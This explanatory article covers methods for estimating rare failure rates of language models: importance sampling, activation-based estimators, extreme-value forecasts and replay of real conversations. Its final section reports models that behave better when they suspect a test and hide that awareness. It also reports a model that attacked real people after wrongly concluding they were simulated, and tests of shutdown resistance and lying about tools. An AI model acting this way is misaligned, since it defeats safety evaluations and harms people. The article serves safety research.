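An ordinary squared error would be of little use here, since an estimate of zero for a probability of 10⁻⁹ would count as almost perfect. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability P to the estimate P̂:

$$\frac{P}{\hat P} - \ln\frac{P}{\hat P} - 1$$

| Error factor | Loss if the estimate is too low | Loss if the estimate is too high |
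|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 94.4 | 3.6 |

The loss penalizes underestimates more heavily than overestimates, as a safety engineer would want. The expected loss is lowest when the estimate is the mean of one's beliefs about the true probability. For someone who thinks 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸ are equally likely, that mean is about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and importance sampling gives an estimate of zero whenever it finds no successful input. Wu and Hilton therefore corrected every method's estimates by replacing each estimate x with axᶜ + b, where b turns zeros into a small positive number. They fitted a, b and c to the true probabilities separately for each method and distribution, leaving out the token they were scoring.

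After this correction, both importance samplers did better than QLD, and QLD did better than GLD. GLD was barely better than giving every token the same well-chosen estimate, which is roughly equivalent to ordinary sampling when nearly all its estimates are zero. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models are harder to approximate with a linear function and depend more on combinations of tokens.

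These results are hard to apply outside the test because the correction's constants are fitted to true probabilities, which an engineer would not have. The engineer would have to rely on the raw estimates. If a method's estimates were always 100 times too high, setting a to 0.01 would correct them exactly. The scores therefore measure how well each method distinguishes rarer tokens from less rare ones, and are only weak evidence that its raw estimates are right.

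### The same test without the correction

Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison on the same three models and eight distributions, but did not correct the raw estimates. They scored them with a new loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero and has a setting for how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. Without the correction, the importance samplers often gave zero for the rarest tokens. QLD never did this, but it tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens.

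They also introduced a method that applies multilevel splitting to activations instead of images. Splitting is awkward to apply to text because a random walk cannot move a small distance from one word to another, but it can move a small distance between activations, which vary continuously. The method fits a heavy-tailed distribution to recorded activations, then moves a population of artificial activations in stages towards those that produce the target output.

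The ranking depended on the penalty for underestimates. When underestimates and overestimates carried about the same penalty, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates carried a much larger penalty, QLD beat the new method because QLD's errors were mostly overestimates. This is a weak reason to trust QLD, because nothing in the method guarantees that it will overestimate, and in the example above its estimate was a hundred times too low.

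The new method has similar weaknesses. Its fitted distribution treats the whitened coordinates as independent, and some of the artificial activations may not correspond to any possible text. Its estimates are less biased than QLD's but vary more from token to token. Across the methods tested, the spread of errors ranged from a factor of about 4 to a factor of about 1,300 (0.6 to 3.1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale).

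The measured probabilities used as true values are also uncertain. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in 2³² inputs, so its measured probability has a standard error of about 48%. This uncertainty is too small to explain the methods' errors, but it can make comparisons less reliable for the rarest tokens.

### A rare output that no search can find

Wu and Hilton argue for continuing to work on activation methods even though importance sampling performed better. Importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output, which is sometimes infeasible. Their example is a model that computes a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Suppose the dangerous outputs are those that begin with 100 zeros. The only known way to find one is to try about 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, or 10³⁰, so any feasible search would almost certainly find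 none and give an estimate of zero. Treating each bit as a fair coin flip gives an estimate of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, without a search.

The same argument applies to adversarial training, which requires inputs that make the model misbehave. If developers can't find any but have a good estimate of the probability of misbehaviour, they could train the model to reduce that estimate instead. Wu and Hilton describe this as a generalisation of adversarial training.

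The zeros that Parulekar and Liu found are a mild version of the hash problem, since the searches missed rare outputs that do occur. But the searches used only 65,536 model calls, and longer ones might have succeeded. Neither experiment includes an output that has a known probability but is practically impossible to find, so the hash argument is still a reason to look for better methods, but it isn't evidence that QLD is one.

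The coin calculation also assumes that nobody chose the dangerous output with a particular input in mind. Suppose the model misbehaves when all 256 bits match a stored value, and that value is the hash of a phrase that one user in a billion types. The true probability is 10⁻⁹, but the coin calculation gives about 10⁻⁷⁷. A search would probably miss the phrase too. To get the right answer, an estimator would need information about where the stored value came from.

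*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) notes that most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide a behaviour this well, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch all of training and record each new structure as it forms.

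Even a correct estimate applies only to the stated input distribution. If somebody who knows the phrase types it on purpose, its probability among ordinary users no longer matters. The 2032 example has the same problem, because the estimate is useful only if the distribution includes enough inputs that look like they come from 2032.

### Realistic prompts and complete answers

Real prompts are not strings of independent tokens, and a harmful answer is usually longer than one token. These two limits affect the methods differently.

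Importance sampling needs the exact probability of each input. This is easy to calculate when tokens are drawn independently, but nobody has a formula for the probability of a prompt that a person types. A second language model could generate prompts and supply their probabilities, but the estimate would then apply to that model's prompts rather than to people's. QLD needs only a sample of inputs, so it could run on recorded conversations. Its independence assumption might be even less accurate there, because natural prompts fall into distinct kinds, such as code and poetry.

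Longer answers are a bigger problem for activation methods. QLD can check whether an artificial activation produces the target because the activation directly determines the next token. But whether a 500-token answer contains usable instructions for making a weapon depends on hundreds of successive activations and on someone's judgement of the text.

Importance sampling extends to complete answers more easily. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model will give a harmful answer if it receives the same prompt many times. The method alters the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then reweights the answers by their probability under the original model. For most prompts in a standard set of harmful requests, 1,000 of these samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones. Unlike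 in Wu and Hilton's problem, the randomness is in the answer instead of the prompt. The comparison can't confirm estimates far below one in 10,000, because 10,000 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answers at that rate.

*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, a 2026 forum post, instead measures failure rates in interpolated versions of a model, which fail more often than the original, and extrapolates to the original's rate. The method works with any pass-or-fail test of an answer, but it relies on a straight-line relationship. The post notes that this relationship is an empirical finding and may not hold elsewhere.

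### Estimates without running the network

ARC has since moved to simpler networks and a more precise goal. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) propose the matching sampling principle, which says it should be possible to estimate a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. A failure probability is one such average.

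For a single neuron, such an estimate can be calculated without sampling. If a ReLU neuron, which replaces negative numbers with zero, receives a standard normal input, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling would take about 21,000 inputs to estimate this average with a standard error of 1%.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this calculation to whole networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. The paper's program describes the activations in each layer by their cumulants. The first cumulants are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a Gaussian distribution. The program calculates how each layer changes the cumulants, without running the network on any input. In a wide random network, each neuron adds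 up many small contributions, so the activations are nearly Gaussian and a few cumulants describe them well.

For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. Wu and colleagues also tested rare events by estimating how often an output would exceed a high threshold. With about as much computation as 5,695 random samples, their program's relative error was under 30% for probabilities of around 2 in a million. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. The program still beat the other methods tested at probabilities down to about 2 in 100 million.

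These results are much better than QLD's, but the problem is also much easier because the networks were untrained and their inputs followed a simple formula. On networks with eight hidden layers, the most detailed version tested was less accurate than sampling. The programs were also often slower in practice, because ARC had done little to optimise them for real hardware. In June 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a public competition for better estimators. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* lists at least $100,000 in prizes. The second phase used random networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, with a deadline of 17 October, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

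Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, tested the principle by developing estimators for several mathematical problems, including counting the solutions of random logic puzzles. ARC also hoped to prove a stronger claim, that some estimator of this kind always has squared errors with a finite sum. Sampling does not meet this standard, because its squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of samples, and the sum of these errors grows without limit as n increases. In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, reported that the stronger claim is true for several kinds of problem but false in general. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample and the disproof. The original principle, which requires only that an estimator match sampling,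 is still open.

Trained networks are the main obstacle. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular high-order departures from a Gaussian distribution important, so the program would need some kind of advice about which ones to track. ARC hopes to update this advice at every training step. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to find and use such structure.

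ARC would also need a description of real inputs. It plans to learn the input distribution from samples, then calculate the network's behaviour on that distribution from the weights. ARC reasons that training may have shaped the network to look safe on the inputs people check, whereas nothing has shaped people's questions to mislead a tester. An error in the learned distribution would still carry over into the estimated failure probability, and ARC says it has spent very little time on this part of the plan.

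In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who now leads ARC, writes that nobody can use an analysis of how GPT-5.6 works to predict how often it will solve simple, randomly generated mathematics problems. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes the work of ARC's researchers obsolete.

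## Chatbots in public use: forecasting rare harmful behaviour from a limited test

Nobody can yet calculate a chatbot's failure probability from its weights, so developers have to test it. A chatbot that gives a harmful answer to one query in a million has a 99.9% chance of passing a test of 1,000 queries, but it would give about 1,000 harmful answers a day if it received a billion queries a day. By the rule of three, passing this test shows only that the failure probability is probably below 0.3%, which would allow up to three million harmful answers a day at the same volume.

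### Rare queries and rare answers

A harmful answer can be rare because few queries provoke it, or because a query provokes it only occasionally. The second is possible because a chatbot chooses its words partly at random and can answer the same query differently each time. If one chatbot always fails on one query in a million, and another fails one time in a million on every query, both have a failure probability of 10⁻⁶. A tester could expose the second chatbot by repeating any query a few million times, but would have to come across the right query to expose the first.

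Most safety tests collect only one answer, or a few, for each query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* measured how much harmful behaviour such tests can miss, by putting 313 plainly harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, at least one answer was harmful for 74% of the requests. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% rate on single answers but a lower rate, 63.9%, with repeated sampling, so the single-answer test missed a difference in safety between the two models.

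### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small set of queries to forecast the rare behaviours that a much larger set will provoke. They start with each query's elicitation probability, p, the probability that a randomly sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. These probabilities are informative even when every answer in the test was harmless, because they distinguish a query with p = 0.001 from a less worrying one with p = 10⁻⁹.

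They convert each probability to a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

A probability of 10⁻⁶ has a score of −2.6, 1% has a score of −1.5 and 50% has a score of 0.4. The scale has no upper limit, so a forecast made on it always converts to a probability below 1.

The forecast relies on extreme-value theory. For many distributions, the largest of a great many independent draws approximately follows one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of exceeding a value x is

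$$S(x) = 1-\exp\left(-e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}\right) \approx e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}$$

The approximation holds for large x, because 1 − e^(−ε) is almost equal to ε when ε is small. Single scores have the same kind of tail with a different μ, since the largest of k scores exceeds a high level about k times as often as one score does. To find the score that one query in n exceeds, set S(x) to 1/n and solve for x:

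$$\psi_n = \mu + \beta \ln n$$

Converting back to a probability gives

$$-\ln p_n = e^{-\mu}\, n^{-\beta}$$

so every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. In practice, Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores in the test, fit a straight line through them against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and extend the line to 1/n.

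Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, so it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity.

| Number of queries, n | Elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
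| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 45% |

The same line gives the probability that a single answer to a random query fails, which is the average of p over all queries. Here it is about 1.3 in a million, and about half of it comes from the riskiest 1 in 22,000 queries. A test of 1,000 queries would probably contain none of these, so half the risk must be inferred from milder queries.

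### How accurate the forecasts were

Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Their main experiment covered requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers measured how likely two Claude models were, before and after safety training, to reply with one particular harmful sentence. They could calculate this from the models' token probabilities without sampling any answers.

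The forecasts were based on tests of 100 to 1,000 queries and were compared with results from much larger sets. The forecasting method fits a line to the ten highest scores, while the baseline fits a bell curve to all of them. The errors below are averaged on a logarithmic scale and then converted to factors.

| Quantity forecast | Size of larger set | Error of tail forecast | Error of bell curve |
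|---|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 10,000–90,000 | 47 times | 235 times |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | – | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 10,000–500,000 | 19 times | 330 times |

The second row uses the probability of a single revealing word instead of a whole sentence. In the last row, sets of more than 100,000 queries reuse some of the same queries.

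The average error, a factor of 47, combines many good forecasts with some very bad ones. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the others were off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Larger tests reduced the average error, to a factor of about 22 with 1,000 queries. The tail forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell-curve forecasts. A low forecast could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

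A model can word harmful advice in countless ways, so one particular sentence represents it poorly. In a smaller experiment, the researchers therefore sampled 100 or more answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by a factor of only 1.5 on average. In three out of four cases, they correctly predicted whether it would exceed 50%. But this version needs about a million answers, so it saves little over a large ordinary test unless the tester can stop sampling early on unpromising queries.

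The other main experiment concerned actions instead of information. Companies that build on a chatbot give it standing instructions, called a system prompt, and some instructions might make it more inclined to seek power or resist being shut down. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about these behaviours. Where no prompt in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, forecasts of the highest probability of that choice were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the bell curve. The gain is modest, and Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when it can respond freely.

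### When the line bends

The forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues argue that this requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but an error in the slope affects the forecast more as the distance grows. A slope fitted to ten scores has a standard error of at least about 30%. In the example above, an error of that size would put the forecast between 0.2% and 6% for 100,000 queries, and between 14% and 72% for a billion.

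These ranges also assume the line stays straight. Suppose one query in 100,000 contains a jailbreak (a wording that gets around the model's refusals) that always works. Among a million queries, about ten would contain it, and the highest elicitation probability would be 100% instead of 6.5%. The failure probability would be at least 10 in a million instead of 1.3. The test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing no such query, in which case its ten highest scores would not change.

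Multilevel splitting had the same weakness with an isolated unsafe region, and this weakness is more likely to matter in public use. In the experiments, one language model wrote all the queries about a substance from a single instruction, so the queries were fairly similar. Real users write in many languages and for many purposes, and when one finds a jailbreak, others copy it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* found that even innocent rewording can change a query's elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude.

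Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries come from the same distribution as queries in use, and they did not study what happens when the distributions differ. They suggest sampling the test queries from past use or a small public trial, then refitting the line as new queries arrive. Refitting would catch a slow change in what people ask, but it would come too late for a behaviour that must not happen even once.

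### Rare answers to a fixed query

The forecast needs elicitation probabilities to work from, and these can be expensive to measure. If a query provokes a harmful answer one time in 10,000, a tester needs about a million samples to measure that rate to within 20%. Two methods from 2026 reduce this number by importance sampling from an altered model that gives harmful answers more often. Each answer has the weight

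$$w = \prod_t \frac{\text{probability of token } t \text{ in the original model}}{\text{probability of token } t \text{ in the altered model}}$$

An answer's weight is a product with one factor per token, so when answers are long, a few samples can dominate the estimate, as in the simulated traffic. If the altered model makes each of 100 tokens 5% more probable, the answer's weight is 1/1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 0.008. The altered model therefore has to stay close to the original while still producing the rare behaviour.

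To keep the importance weights from becoming extreme, the activation method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* blends the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, and can switch back to the original model after the opening words of the answer. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. These estimates were checked against 10,000 ordinary samples per query, which is too few to confirm much smaller probabilities.

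In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter the model's weights instead. Their program gradually adjusts the weights to make the event more common, and limits the adjustments when a few samples begin to dominate the estimate. It follows a score that indicates progress towards the event, so it can start without any examples of the event. The activation method needs some harmful answers to begin with, and finding them is the main difficulty when the behaviour is very rare.

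To check their estimates, Yang and colleagues chose more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as 10⁻⁹. For one family of events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, their method needed on average over 800 times less computation than ordinary sampling, including the computation used to alter the model. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷, 95% of repeated estimates using 128 samples each were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, whereas ordinary sampling with 128 answers would almost always have found no examples of the event.

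This is much stronger evidence about very rare answers than the activation method has, but it comes from easier material. The models were GPT-2 Small, from 2019, and a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion weights, because repeating hundreds of estimates on a larger model would have taken too much computation. The events were defined exactly, so a program could check for them. Whether a long answer gives real help to a poisoner is a matter of judgement, and a score used to guide the search towards such answers may find only some of them. The estimate would then leave out the kinds of answer that the altered model seldom produces.

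The failure probability in use is an average over everything people ask, so even a perfect estimate for one query isn't enough to determine it. A developer could measure 1,000 queries exactly and still miss the one in 22,000 that account for half the risk. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* combines the two approaches by basing an extreme-value forecast on its estimates for single queries. It reports accurate predictions of average and worst-case harm on new queries, but the forecast still depends on which queries the tester starts with.

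### Replaying real conversations

A company that already runs a chatbot has records of what people ask. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used OpenAI's records to forecast how often a new model would misbehave.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
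2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have a grader, which is another language model with fixed instructions, count each kind. Its share of the answers is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models released between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues used conversations with GPT-5.2 to forecast how often its successor, GPT-5.4, would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They fixed the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the results. The table shows six of the 20 kinds, in cases per 100,000 answers.

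| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had looked something up. The forecast for this behaviour was 21 times too low, the worst of the 20 forecasts.

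Replay did better than OpenAI's usual test, which consists of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, both methods covered 13 cases in which a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. This is expected, because prompts chosen for their difficulty are a poor guide to how often a model fails on ordinary ones.

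For GPT-5.4, a much simpler forecast, that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2, did about as well overall as replay. Replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average error, by the measure chosen in advance, was no lower. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 more stable rates. A developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change, so replay is more useful as a warning of large changes than as a replacement for the last measured rate.

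The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay software and the real service, such as tools that behaved differently. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, which removes any change in what users ask, the large errors remained. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

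Copying the service is hardest for agents, which read files, run programs and make changes as they work. The researchers can't run an unreleased model on live systems, so another language model has to simulate the responses of the agent's tools. In a trial with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, a third model tried to tell the real session from the simulated one. At first, it mistook the simulation for the real session 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original session, the code and a record of past tool responses.

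OpenAI announced in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) that it had started using replay in its pre-release safety reviews.

### What the records leave out

The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also excluded temporary chats, business customers, programs that call the model directly, and any conversation with an attached file. These exclusions protect privacy or reflect technical limits, but they could bias the rates, for example because people who want help with a crime have a reason to use temporary chats.

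Outside researchers can't see the records, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants had agreed to share them. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That increase is small given that the data were at least two years old, so outsiders could make rough forecasts for ordinary chat.

The rates also depend on the grader. Comparing the forecast with real use can't reveal the grader's mistakes, because the same grader does both counts. It flagged 3.7 answers per 100,000 as breaking the rules on self-harm. If it flagged three harmless answers per 100,000, about four fifths of the flagged answers would be false alarms, yet the forecast could still exactly match the rate measured in real use.

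Replay uses questions that people asked the old model, so it misses the new tasks people bring when a new model can do more. How people use a model also changes between releases. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in service than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues conclude that they should probably have used only the latest conversations rather than those from a longer period.

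The test is likely to miss very rare failures. The search for new kinds of misbehaviour covered about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, and the researchers assumed that it would find anything that appeared at least ten times. They calculated that this rules out new kinds with a rate above 2.9 per 100,000, which would produce about 20 cases on average. At a billion answers a day, a behaviour just below that limit would occur almost 29,000 times a day. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest that later versions could oversample risky conversations and correct for the oversampling, as importance sampling does.

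### When the model recognises a test

All these estimates assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. But a language model's behaviour depends on its whole input, and the input in a test often looks like a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this problem. It was published in December by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before release. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that in 96% of cases in a test of alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation.

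A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. If it does act on it, the effect is a distribution shift, because signs of a test are common in testing and rare in use. As with ordinary and shifted polyp pictures, the overall failure rate is a weighted average of the rate when the model suspects a test and the rate when it doesn't.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gives an idea of how far apart these two rates can be. In an environment designed to tempt models into cheating, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. With one added line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The post calls its results very tentative, and they come from a single environment.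 But if a model had failure rates of 7% and 34% and suspected a test in 96% of test cases and 5% of real ones, the test would report 8% and the rate in use would be 33%.

A larger test of the same kind wouldn't correct this, because the confidence interval would only narrow around the wrong value. A cautious tester might count only the cases in which the model didn't suspect it was being tested. With 1,000 cases and a suspicion rate of 96%, that leaves 40. If none of the 40 is a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 7%, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 cases were counted and none was a failure.

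The tester would also have to know which 40 cases to keep, and the model's own statements are an unreliable way to tell. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed that it knew in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic also looks for signs of awareness inside the network. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of the company's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge model linked awareness of a test to a specific choice Mythos made. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether those choices made Mythos look better or worse, or by how much. Testers would need that estimate to correct the measured rate.

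*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents at OpenAI responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did, and performance moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. This suggests that models often misjudge what they are expected to do in a test.

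A model may also behave worse because it thinks its situation isn't real. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model says it thinks the setting is artificial, because a model that reaches this conclusion too easily can also reach it in real use.

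Recognising a test can therefore raise or lower the measured rate, and the most direct remedy is to remove the signs of a test. Replay does this fairly well. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations were evaluations or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from every conventional test as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. In tests for scheming, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment evaluation in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.007% in replay. These figures are for a model older than Mythos 5.2 and for ordinary chat, where a replayed conversation is identical to a real one up to the last message. An agent working with simulated tools has many more chances to notice a flaw in the simulation.
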